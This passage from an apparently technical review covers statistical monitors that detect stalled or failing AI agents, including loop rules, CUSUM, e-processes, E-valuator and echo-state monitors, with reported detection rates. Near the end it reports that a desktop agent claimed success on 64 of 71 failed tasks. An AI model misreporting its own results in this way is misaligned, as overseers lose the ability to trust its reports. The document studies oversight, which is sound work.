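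A lack of durable change can also mean that the work is finished. In *RADAgent*, Guo, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran a 16-stage genetics pipeline with an open 30-billion-parameter model. In 6 of 169 stage executions, the model used up its 200 allowed tool calls although valid output files were already on disk. These count as stalls under the definition used here because the goal was already complete, so more steps could not advance it. The harness checked the files, accepted them and moved on, which was the right response.

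### Cycles, recurring errors and near-repetition

ToolPulse has three further rules that go beyond identical calls. The first labels each step by its purpose, such as "search", "edit" or "test run with failure", and raises an alarm when a sequence of labels occurs three times in a row, even if the calls themselves differ. In the pilot, Yang and colleagues also tried sequences of tool names alone, but these could not distinguish reasonable iteration from a loop.

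Another rule reduces each error to a signature consisting of the tool, the type of error and a fingerprint of the message. It raises an alarm when two errors with the same signature occur within a short stretch and the agent has changed neither the program nor its environment in between. An agent that edits the code and gets the same error again does not trigger the alarm.

The last rule targets near-repetition, in which no call or label sequence repeats but the steps look very similar. It turns each step into a list of numbers: the length of the reasoning, hashes of the tool name and arguments, the length of the result, the execution time and whether there was an error. It then splits the most recent steps into three equal windows and measures the distance between each pair of windows. If all three distances fall below a threshold, it raises an alarm.

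Yang and colleagues tested the rules on 90 bugs with three models and four kinds of advice to the agent, which gave 1,080 monitored runs. Another language model judged whether the alarms were justified, except for alarms about identical calls, which counted as justified by definition.

| Rule | Runs with an alarm | Alarms | Share judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | 34 | 164 | not judged |
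| Cycle of labels | 42 | 48 | 60% |
| Same error, no change in between | 101 | 154 | 71% |
| Similar windows | 570 | 1,841 | 62% |

The near-repetition rule fired in more than half of all runs, and 700 of its alarms were unjustified. That is far too many for a rule that ends runs, but perhaps tolerable for one that only sends a short message. The alarm count is also inflated because 1,124 of the alarms came from a single kind of advice, under which the rule often fired on several steps in a row. The judge could also read up to three steps from after the alarm, which a live monitor cannot do.

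The error rule has the best record, probably because it requires both a repeated failure and no attempt to change anything. The agents behaved better with ToolPulse but did not fix many more bugs. They fixed 101 of 270 without it and between 99 and 105 with it, depending on the advice.

### Repetition in runs that succeed

How strongly a repeat indicates failure depends heavily on the agent and the task. Yu and colleagues counted the runs in which Jev, working alone, took the same action at least three times in the same state in ALFWorld (household tasks), MapReader (finding and fetching objects with a map) and a cooking game. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a comparable count for a coding agent on 60 real software bugs. They looked for failure signatures (the first error line of a failing output) that occurred more than once in a run.

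| Setting | Failed runs with repetition | Successful runs with repetition | Failure rate, all runs | Failure rate, runs with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 30 of 30 | 14 of 104 | 22% | 68% |
| MapReader | 61 of 61 | 3 of 39 | 61% | 95% |
| Cooking | 44 of 46 | 7 of 54 | 46% | 86% |
| Coding | 9 of 10 | 36 of 50 | 17% | 20% |

Repeating an action was a strong sign of failure on MapReader, where 61 of the 64 runs that did so failed. On ALFWorld, only 30 of 44 did, so a rule that ended every repeating run would have stopped 14 that succeeded. In the coding runs, a repeated error barely predicts failure. It raises the probability of failure from 17% to 20%, and ending each run at the first repeat would have stopped 36 of the 50 successful runs.

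The coding rule is looser because it needs only two occurrences and ignores what the agent did between them. The agents also differ. Jev does not reason about why an action failed, and many of its loops lasted until the 100-step limit. A coding agent may reproduce a bug on purpose, attempt a fix and reproduce it again, so the same error line can recur while the agent is making progress.

The games probably also make the rule look slightly better than it is, because nearly all of Jev's failed runs lasted the full 100 steps and so had more chances to repeat something than a short successful run had. A live monitor would have to classify a run much earlier.

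### A cheap rule that calls in a judge

Because a repeated error is such weak evidence of a stall in coding runs, Li and colleagues use it only to decide when to call a language model. After each tool call, a simple check looks for repeated failure signatures, a high density of errors or an unusually long run, without calling a model. If it finds any of these, a judge model receives a short digest of recent commands, edited files and errors, and decides whether the agent is stuck in a loop or making progress on a difficult task.

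"Unusually long" depends on the repository. The limit is

$$B = \beta \cdot Q_p,$$

where $Q_p$ is a high percentile of the number of turns in earlier successful runs on the same repository and $\beta$ is a safety margin above 1. If that percentile were 40 turns and the margin 1.25, the judge would take a look after turn 50. Crossing the limit does not stop the run by itself. This is sensible, because in one repository the failed runs averaged 45 turns against 20 for successful ones, but in another the gap was only 36 against 31.

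The agent continues if the judge finds progress or is unsure. If the judge is confident that the agent is stuck, the agent first gets a message asking for a different approach. The harness ends the run only if the pattern returns and the judge reaches the same verdict. Well past the limit, however, the harness stops a run without the judge's agreement if the agent is simultaneously re-editing the same work, producing many errors and repeating a failure signature.

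Li and colleagues tested this guard on its own with two models on 277 bugs, three times each. Average cost fell by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and by 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. The success rate rose from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet but fell from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus, so the guard had no consistent effect on success. The savings come from the whole procedure, including the messages to the agent, so they do not measure how often the judge was right. A judge that reads a digest of the log also has the weakness that Park and Choi found, which is that it cannot recognise a lack of progress if the evidence is missing from the digest.

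### Useless work that never repeats

An agent can stop repeating itself and still make no progress. Yu and colleagues tested two controls that forced Jev to choose a different action whenever their repetition rule fired. On MapReader, the number of steps beyond the repetition threshold fell from 5,462 to 42 with one control and 37 with the other. Breaking the loops helped, raising success from 39% to 62%, but 38 of the 100 tasks still failed with hardly any repetition. A monitor that only counted repeats would have detected almost nothing in those runs.

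Guo and colleagues' harness detected repeated identical calls 14 times and prompted the model to stop and summarise. This ended the loop in 12 cases, but the pipeline stage still failed in four of those.

Aimless exploration is even harder to catch with a rule. Yang and colleagues decided not to raise live alarms for it, because a very broad search may be justified when a bug involves many parts of a program. Instead, after the runs had ended, they picked out steps that took unusually long or returned unusually long results, and a language model judged 3,191 of these in context. It found 799 cases of excessive exploration in 400 of 1,350 runs (about 30%), whereas ToolPulse's rule for identical calls fired in about 3% of the monitored runs. Excessive exploration is not always a stall, since the agent may eventually find what it needs, but the gap suggests that exact repetition accounts for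 only a small part of the wasted work in coding runs.

Rules that match calls or errors also miss the lost agent from the first section, and the stall counter rises as fast for the agent that is about to fix the bug as it does for the lost one. If the two agents' records differ at all, the difference may consist of small shifts across many steps. No single shift would justify an alarm, so a monitor would have to add them up over time.

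## How change-point detection accumulates evidence of a stall

Factory engineers had to accumulate evidence of small shifts long before anyone built AI agents. A machine that slips slightly out of adjustment produces a few more bad parts, but no single part proves that anything has changed. Statisticians treat such problems as sequential change-point detection, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field. Observations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ follow one distribution, $f_0$, until a change at an unknown time, and another, $f_1$, from then on. The monitor should raise an alarm soon after the change, but rarely before it.

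For a stall, the observation could be whether a step made a durable change. A step that didn't is a quiet step. To illustrate, we can use invented rates in which 30% of a healthy agent's steps are quiet and 80% of a stalled agent's are, though a hard phase would raise the healthy rate. A single quiet step is weak evidence of a stall, since a healthy agent takes one about every three steps, so the monitor has to decide when there have been too many.

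### Single-step limits and moving averages

A Shewhart chart, used in industrial quality control, compares each observation with a fixed limit. A timeout works the same way, because it checks one tool call and ignores all the earlier ones. Xie and colleagues explain that checking each observation on its own is the best way to catch a change at the step where it happens, but is slow to find small, lasting changes because it ignores the past. It hardly works with a yes/no signal, because the only possible alarm is one at every quiet step, which a healthy agent would trigger after 3.3 steps on average.

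An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) does use the past. Let $x_t$ be 1 for a quiet step and 0 otherwise. The average is

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1},$$

where $\lambda$, usually between 0.05 and 0.3, sets how fast old steps lose weight. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a step from ten steps ago has a weight of about 2%. A common limit is three standard deviations above the healthy mean, which comes to 0.76 in this example.

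If $z$ starts at the healthy mean of 0.3, five quiet steps in a row push it over the limit. But if the agent has just made a long series of durable changes, $z$ starts close to 0 and the alarm goes off only after seven quiet steps. The agent's earlier good work delays the alarm, although that work doesn't show whether the agent is stuck now.

### CUSUM

CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this by discarding the healthy past. It starts by measuring how strongly each step points to a stall. A quiet step is $0.8/0.3 \approx 2.67$ times as likely from a stalled agent as from a healthy one. A step with a durable change is only $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$ times as likely. If the steps are independent, these likelihood ratios multiply from step to step, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The evidence from one step is

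$$\ell(x_t) = \log \frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)},$$

so a quiet step adds 0.98 and a step with a change subtracts 1.25.

If the monitor knew that a stall could only have begun at step $k$, it would add up the evidence from step $k$ onwards. Since it doesn't know $k$, it uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. It can do this without storing the history:

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\bigr).$$

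This works because a stretch of steps with a negative sum is evidence against a stall, so the best starting point must come after it. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

The statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM method in 1954 for inspecting manufactured goods. The version for yes/no signals is the Bernoulli CUSUM. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on how agents can safely reuse stored reasoning, credits this version to Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999). Dubey computes a separate Bernoulli CUSUM for each signal on recorded agent runs.

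Take $h = 6.9$, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Seven quiet steps in a row bring $S$ from zero to 6.87, just short of the threshold, and the eighth raises the alarm. Here is a mixed sequence in which the stall begins at step 6:

| Steps | Agent's state | What the steps did | $S$ after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | change | 0 |
| 2–3 | healthy | quiet, quiet | 0.98, 1.96 |
| 4–5 | healthy | change, change | 0.71, 0 |
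| 6–8 | stalled | quiet, quiet, quiet | 0.98, 1.96, 2.94 |
| 9 | stalled | change | 1.69 |
| 10–13 | stalled | four quiet steps | 2.67, 3.65, 4.63, 5.61 |
| 14 | stalled | quiet | 6.59 |
| 15 | stalled | quiet | 7.57, alarm |

At step 5 the sum would have fallen to −0.54, so CUSUM sets it to zero, discarding the evidence from the two quiet steps before it. At step 9 the stalled agent changes a file. A counter of consecutive quiet steps would reset, but CUSUM keeps more than half of its evidence. It raises the alarm on the tenth step of the stall.

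### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length is the expected number of healthy steps before a false alarm. With the threshold at $\log \gamma$, it is at least $\gamma$, so a threshold of $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ guarantees an average of at least 1,000 healthy steps. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rule on a model's written reasoning, where an alarm means the model has settled on an answer and can stop.

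*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) proves the guarantee by adding up likelihood ratios, one for each possible onset so far, each covering the steps since that onset. In a healthy run, this total grows by exactly 1 per step on average, because the existing ratios keep their expected value and each step adds a new ratio with an expected value of 1. When CUSUM raises an alarm, at least one of the ratios has reached 1,000, so the total has too. In a healthy run, an alarm therefore takes at least 1,000 steps on average.

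The guarantee is only a lower bound on the average run length. In the example, counting the possible sequences of quiet steps and changes gives an average of about 5,000. This exceeds the bound partly because $S$ usually jumps well past the threshold instead of landing on it.

The delay follows from how fast $S$ rises. In a stalled run, a step adds on average

$$0.8 \times 0.98 - 0.2 \times 1.25 \approx 0.53,$$

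so $S$ needs about $6.9/0.53 \approx 13$ steps to reach the threshold. In a healthy run, the average step contributes −0.58, which keeps $S$ near zero. The figure of 0.53 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how easy they are to tell apart. If stalled agents had a quiet rate of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the monitor knew this, the divergence would drop to 0.09 and the delay would rise to about 80 steps.

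Raising the threshold adds fairly little detection delay. Making the guaranteed run length ten times longer raises the threshold by only 2.3, which adds about four steps of delay.

CUSUM also has the smallest possible worst-case delay, though Page had no proof of this. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed a way to compare detection rules. Among all rules with an average run length of at least $\gamma$, the best one has the smallest average delay in the worst case, taken over every possible onset and every possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves $S$ at zero when the stall begins. Lorden showed that CUSUM becomes optimal by this criterion as $\gamma$ grows, which was the first result of its kind according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every $\gamma$, as *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025)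 recounts.

CUSUM's advantage over a simple rule can still be modest. In the example, a rule that raises an alarm after seven quiet steps in a row runs for an average of about 6,500 steps before a false alarm, close to CUSUM's 5,000. It takes an average of 19 steps to catch a stall, compared with 13 for CUSUM. Catching a stall six steps sooner is more likely to justify CUSUM's added complexity if each step is a long experiment than if it is a file search.

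### Wrong rates and dependent steps

The optimality proofs assume that both distributions are known and that the steps are independent. Neither is true of agents.

Suppose the monitor's model assumes that a stalled agent is quiet on 80% of steps, but this agent repeatedly makes an edit, checks it, undoes it and checks again. Every second step is a durable change, so $S$ alternates between 0.98 and 0 and never raises an alarm. If the agent instead made changes at random on half of its steps, the average delay before an alarm would be roughly 100 steps. The break-even point is a quiet rate of 56%. Below that, the evidence falls on average even though the agent has stalled, and only a chance run of quiet steps can trigger the alarm. *Many Steps into One* notes that most analyses of CUSUM with wrong rates exclude this case by requiring the evidence to rise after the onset.

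Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much a wrong statistical model delays detection on real data. The task was to detect the token at which a language model begins to make things up, using 33 features of the text. Itkin set each detector to average 100 tokens between false alarms. A CUSUM that assumed independent, bell-shaped features took an average of 41 tokens to react, while a neural network trained on labelled examples to weigh the features took 11–13. These averages cover only the onsets that a detector caught, less than a third of the total. Including missed onsets, the delay was 56–66 tokens.

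Itkin also calculated a theoretical minimum of 1.3 tokens. That calculation relies on the same bell-shaped model that did badly as a detector, so the true minimum could be quite different. Most of the network's improvement over a linear model came from better scores for individual tokens, and only about a quarter came from accumulating scores over time. A better signal may therefore help a monitor more than a better way of accumulating it.

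Dependence between steps mainly causes false alarms. An agent's steps depend on what it has just read and done, so Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating the whole interaction as a dependent process. Suppose a healthy agent is still quiet on 30% of its steps, but in bursts, with a 0.7 probability that one quiet step follows another. The chance that a quiet step leads to seven more is then $0.7^7 \approx 8\%$, against 0.02% if the steps were independent. A new burst begins about every 11 steps, so the average run length drops below about 135 steps, compared with the 1,000 or more that the monitor's designer expected.

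*Change, dependence, and discovery* describes how the statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998. The monitor compares how likely each step is for a healthy agent and for a stalled one, given everything before it. A quiet step that follows another would then be much weaker evidence of a stall. Under suitable conditions, CUSUM is again close to optimal for large $\gamma$. But the designer now has to know how both healthy and stalled agents behave after every possible history, which is difficult when even the two overall rates are uncertain.

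### Why a per-step guarantee is weak over a long run

An average run length of 1,000 steps sounds safe, but people who run agents usually care about the share of healthy runs that a monitor interrupts. If each healthy step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the average run length is 1,000, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 500 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

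In a run of 40 steps, the chance of a false alarm is 4%. The same monitor therefore meets a 5% false-alarm limit on short runs but far exceeds it on long ones. The CUSUM in the example does better than its guarantee, but with an average run length of about 5,000 steps, it would still interrupt nearly a tenth of healthy 500-step runs.

Itkin ran into the same problem with texts of about 120 tokens. Limiting false alarms to 1% of texts would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token, roughly a hundred times lower than the 1% per token used in the tests.

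*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) distinguishes three possible guarantees for a monitor: a minimum average run length, a maximum chance of a false alarm within a fixed number of steps, and a maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm. A long average run length does not imply the third guarantee, because a test with a fixed chance of a false alarm at every step is certain to raise one eventually, however small that chance is.

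### E-processes

An e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Here the hypothesis is that the run is healthy. The e-process starts at 1 and is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when one decides to stop.

Betting gives a good intuition. Start with one coin and stake everything you have at each step on the agent being stalled. A quiet step multiplies your money by 2.67 and a durable change multiplies it by 0.29. If the agent is healthy, the average multiplier is

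$$0.3 \times 2.67 + 0.7 \times 0.29 \approx 1,$$

so the game is fair and you have no reason to expect a profit. If you become rich anyway, the agent probably isn't healthy.

Ville's inequality makes this precise. If the run is healthy, the chance that an e-process $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$:

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

With a threshold of 20, the monitor can check after every step of a run of any length, and the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. Ramdas and Wang, in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), describe the inequality behind this guarantee as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once.

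The true chance of a false alarm is usually lower than $\alpha$. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses why the threshold is too cautious for runs of limited length. One reason, which Ramdas and Wang also discuss, is overshoot, where the bettor's money jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. Three quiet steps at the start of the example bring the money to 19, just short of the threshold of 20, and a fourth brings it to 51.

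The bigger drawback is that a single e-process reacts slowly to a late stall. It never resets, so a long healthy stretch drives $M_t$ close to zero. After 100 healthy steps, the logarithm of $M_t$ has fallen to about −58. If the agent then stalls, $M_t$ takes around 115 stalled steps to recover and reach the threshold.

CUSUM solves this by resetting, which amounts to starting a new bettor with one coin at every step and watching the richest one. Each new bettor adds another chance of a false alarm, so Song warns that the guarantee for a single e-process does not carry over to the maximum of many restarted ones unless the false-alarm budget is divided among them.

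Most agent harnesses have a step limit, which makes it easy to cap the false-alarm probability for a whole run. With a limit of 500 steps, there are 500 possible onsets, so a 5% cap divided equally allows each onset 0.01%. By Ville's inequality, the detector stays within that cap if it raises an alarm only when the likelihood ratio starting at one of these onsets reaches 10,000. This is an ordinary CUSUM with a threshold of $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. It flags at most 5% of healthy runs, and the average delay rises only from 13 to 17 steps.

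If the run has no step limit, the shares can shrink as it goes on. If a start at step $k$ gets a share of $\alpha/(k(k+1))$, the shares add up to $\alpha$ even over an endless run. A stall at step 100 would then take about 23 steps to detect, and later stalls would take gradually longer.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) uses restarted e-processes to remove the assumption of independence, and its hypothesis that the agent is healthy can cover a range of behaviour. It again guarantees an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$, so it has the same weakness over long runs.

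### E-valuator

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) applied e-processes to agents. Their method uses scores from a verifier, a separate model that rates the run after every step, for instance by estimating the probability that the agent will succeed. Stopping a run when this estimate falls below 5% does not limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues construct an example in which a 1% cutoff would stop half of the runs that were going to succeed, even though the verifier is perfectly calibrated.

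E-valuator instead tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed. Its evidence is the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far:

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}{p_{\text{succeed}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}.$$

If both distributions were known, this would be an exact e-process and the threshold could be $1/\alpha$. They aren't, so the method estimates the ratio from past runs with known outcomes:

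1. For each step number $t$, it trains a simple classifier that reads the first $t$ scores and estimates the probability of success, $g_t$.
2. It turns this into a likelihood ratio by correcting for the overall share of successful runs, $\pi$:
$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$
If 80% of all runs succeed and the classifier gives this run a 50% chance, the ratio is 4. Even odds are bad news for an agent that usually succeeds.
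3. It sets the threshold from the highest ratio in each successful run of a second set, much as Dubey does with healthy runs.

The last step is necessary because an estimated ratio isn't an exact e-process, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. Sadhuka and colleagues also add a safety margin to account for the limited number of runs. With their settings and a 5% budget, setting the threshold alone requires at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the method sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm.

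The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, an advantage over the basic CUSUM. But the successful runs used for calibration must be independent draws from the same distribution as future successful runs. Like the monitor of Liang and colleagues, the method predicts failure rather than stalls, and it does not model an onset.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of maths problems and questions, with two tool-using agents and one model that reasoned step by step. They calibrated it on 20% of the runs, tested it on the rest and repeated this for 50 random splits. The table shows their results at a false-alarm budget of 40% for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

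| Rule | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's estimate falls below 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's estimate with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of the $1/\alpha$ threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator caught more failing runs than the other rule that stayed within the budget, partly because the other rule was stricter and used less than a third of its budget. A 40% budget is also far too high for stopping runs that someone needs.

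On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so it used only about 2% fewer tokens per correct answer. Many of its alarms there came right after the first step, before a stall could have developed. The verifiers were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm when a single score crosses a calibrated threshold, without accumulating evidence. They tested both on two sets of harmful conversations and on maths solutions from two models, but not on tool-using agents. The version of E-valuator with a threshold of $1/\alpha$ exceeded false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10% on maths solutions from one of the models, as one would expect when the ratio is only an estimate. The calibrated version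 stayed within budget throughout.

When each monitor was set to stay within its budget with high confidence, calibrated E-valuator and the simple threshold caught similar shares of wrong maths solutions. E-valuator caught more of the harmful conversations in one set and fewer in the other. The simple threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the wrong maths solutions. This comparison slightly favours the simple threshold, because each monitor's delays include only the cases it caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower.

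This disagrees with Sadhuka and colleagues, who found that a calibrated threshold on the raw score caught far fewer failures. One possible explanation is that Schirmer and colleagues used a stronger verifier for the maths problems. Adding scores up helps less if a single score already separates good runs from bad ones. In their tests, the choice of signal mattered more than the choice of rule. With a budget of about 30%, the monitors flagged more than 90% of one model's wrong maths solutions with the verifier's scores, but only around half with the model's own token probabilities.

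## What change-point monitors have caught in recorded agent runs

CUSUM, as described so far, requires a monitor's designer to know how both stalled and healthy agents behave. People who run agents rarely have a labelled set of stalls, but they usually have plenty of runs that went well. Dubey's monitor therefore learns only healthy behaviour and treats any lasting departure from it as a sign of failure. It caught many of the failures that Dubey caused on purpose, but did poorly on a small set that occurred naturally.

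### How the monitor works

After each step, the monitor computes 43 numbers in three groups, or channels:

- The text channel summarises the step's output in 32 numbers. A hash function computes them from the text's three-character sequences, so this needs no language model.
- The uncertainty channel has four numbers, which describe how low a probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
- The action channel records the type of action, how long it took, the length of the output and whether there was an error.

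For each channel, a small echo-state network predicts the next step's numbers from the run so far. It passes the data through a fixed random network that retains a trace of earlier steps, and training on healthy runs adjusts only a final linear layer. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a conventional recurrent network.

The monitor then measures how wrong the guess was. Let $x_{t,d}$ be the channel's $d$-th number at step $t$, $\hat{x}_{t,d}$ the prediction, and $\sigma_d$ the typical error on healthy runs. The surprise is

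$$q_t = \max_d \left(\frac{\hat{x}_{t,d} - x_{t,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2,$$

so an error four times the typical size gives a surprise of 16. Dubey averages this over several random networks and feeds it into a CUSUM:

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + z(q_t) - \kappa\bigr).$$

Here $z(q_t)$ is the surprise on a standardised scale, and $\kappa$ is a fixed allowance that keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Together they replace the log-likelihood ratio. Since the score no longer compares two known distributions, the guarantee on average run length doesn't apply, so Dubey sets the threshold from the highest scores in a separate set of healthy runs.

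Each channel has its own CUSUM, and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three crosses the threshold. A single average over all 43 numbers would hide a change that affects only the four uncertainty numbers. In simulated tests, a conventional recurrent network with the same three CUSUMs did better than the echo-state network, so the separate channels seem to matter more than the type of predictor.

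Surprise can reveal a loop even though a loop is easy to predict. The predictor learned from healthy runs, in which one step rarely repeats the last, so it presumably keeps predicting a change that doesn't come.

### Injected failures

Dubey's data consist of 2,823 runs, 770 of them with live agents using real tools. The agents ran on three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many runs Dubey deliberately caused a failure, for example by corrupting what a tool returned, so when it began is known. The table gives detection rates for nine collections of real runs, not all of which contain every type of failure.

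| Injected failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine collections |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

Loops and cascading tool errors are the failures most like stalls, and the monitor usually caught most of them. However, the share it caught varied so widely that a good result in one deployment is weak evidence of how it will do in the next.

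The result for changed goals applies only to abrupt changes. Dubey tested monitors that rely on step-by-step surprise, and none of them caught gradual drift, because each step stays close to what would be expected from the previous ones. The lost agent from the first section would probably be hard to catch too, because it kept reading and searching much as before.

An agent that receives the wrong document may also keep working normally. Dubey therefore added nine features based on the content of tool results, such as how well a result matches the query. These features raised detection from 27% to 58% on 313 runs with corrupted content, and slightly improved detection of other failures. Corrupted content mainly causes wrong answers, but an agent that relies on a bad document can also waste many steps on it.

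### The headline result comes from a simulator

One published abstract of Dubey's paper reports that the monitor detects 71% of failures in the 2,823 recorded runs at a 5% false-alarm budget, with an AUROC of 0.872. According to the body of the paper, these figures come from a simulator instead. The simulator generates the monitor's input signals directly, without a language model, so its designer decides how each kind of failure affects them. The 71% therefore measures how well the monitor finds patterns the designer put there. Dubey says the paper bases no claim about deployment on the simulator.

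On a long research task with real tools, the monitor detected 57% of injected failures when the agent ran on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 38% when it ran on Gemini.

### The monitor needs time after the onset

The detection gap between Qwen and Gemini comes from how long failing runs continued after the onset. The median was eight steps for Qwen and four for Gemini. Among runs with similar time left, detection was 56% for Qwen and 53% for Gemini.

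CUSUM misses any run that ends before its sum reaches the threshold. A memoryless detector, like a Shewhart chart, scores each step on its own, so it doesn't need evidence to build up.

Dubey compared the monitor with a memoryless detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a step lies from the average healthy step while allowing for how the signals vary together. Across 1,002 runs with injected failures, the echo-state monitor caught 645 and the memoryless detector 429. The difference in detection rate grew with the time available:

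| Steps after the onset | Advantage of the echo-state monitor |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

These 1,002 runs appear to include some from the simulator, where runs are long, so the last figure may be too high for real agents. On two sets of short research runs, the memoryless detector had the higher AUROC (0.848 against 0.777, and 0.665 against 0.556).

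A test on another group's dataset, AFTraj-2K, shows the same pattern. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the dataset, which has about 2,300 runs where several agents work together on maths, coding and research questions. Some of the failures are natural. Zhang and colleagues created others by altering one step of a successful run, letting the agents continue from there and keeping the run if it then failed. The onset of each failure is the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

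Dubey applied the monitor to the 1,882 runs with at least four steps. The AUROC was 0.745, but at a 5% budget the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as flagging one run in twenty at random. Both results are possible because AUROC covers all thresholds, whereas at a tight budget the monitor catches only the failing runs that score higher than nearly all healthy ones.

Most of the 771 failed runs ended too soon after the decisive error for the monitor to catch them. In 61% of the failures, at most three steps followed the error, and the monitor caught none of these. Only 53 failed runs continued for nine or more steps after the error. The monitor caught about 27 of those (51%), while the memoryless detector caught 17%. In total, the monitor caught roughly 37 failures.

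The 4.8% figure is less discouraging for stall detection than it looks. A mistake just before the end of a short run is not a stall, and an agent stuck for an hour produces plenty of steps for the monitor to analyze. But 53 runs are a small sample, and a decisive error may not lead to a stall, even in a long run.

### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey also collected 30 runs without injecting anything. The model ran at a high temperature, which makes its output more random, and 11 runs failed. In seven, the agent silently stopped before finishing. In three, it invented a count, and in one, it mixed unsupported material into what it had retrieved.

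The monitors' AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to score failed runs as less suspicious than successful ones. With so few runs, the standard error is about 0.11, and this reversal could be due to chance. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts. Even with a baseline from runs at the same temperature, they flagged 36% of healthy runs.

None of the 11 failures was a loop or another long stall, so these runs hardly test stall detection. They do test the false-alarm rate, and an alarm that interrupts a third of healthy runs is unusable. The low AUROC may partly reflect run length, because the CUSUM score has little time to rise when an agent gives up early. A five-line check of whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven silent stops with no false alarms.

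Simple checks also beat the monitor on a set of runs in which the agent had to report a total. The monitor caught 54% of the failures and flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. Dubey's checks recomputed the total from the tool results and tested whether the agent had made every required call. They caught 96% of the failures and flagged no healthy runs. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at these failures, but they still caught 93% of the failures in 120 new runs, with no false alarms. Such checks only work if someone can specify in advance what a finished task must contain.

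Agents also often stop too early in customer service. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 660 such runs, of which 596 failed. In 89% of the failures, the agent had done nothing that made the goal impossible to reach and had simply stopped, often by handing the customer to a human. An agent can stop early without repeating any steps, and a detector designed to find repeated cycles had an AUROC of 0.67, no better than counting steps (0.72).

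### A test on desktop tasks

Natural failures do include long stalls, and a second CUSUM monitor caught many of them. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested the monitor on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The agent used Qwen3.7-Plus, a much stronger model than the small ones in Dubey's runs, and failed 71 tasks. In 64 of these, the agent claimed success at the end, so asking it whether it had succeeded would not have revealed the failure.

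The monitor adds up six signals at each step and feeds the sum into one CUSUM. The signals include the number of tokens the agent writes, how unusual the step is compared with successful runs, whether the screen shows anything new, and how often the agent's reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles". The threshold comes from successful runs alone.

With a 10% budget, the monitor caught 30 of the 71 failures (42%) and flagged 6.6% of successful runs. In the failures it caught, the alarm came a median of 31 steps before the end. Nobody labelled the onsets, so the detection delay is unknown.

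Failed runs tend to be long, so Kumar and colleagues compared the monitor with two simpler alarms, a CUSUM on the number of tokens and one that went off at a fixed step.

| False-alarm budget | Six signals | Tokens only | Step count only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 42% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 61% | 38% | 47% |

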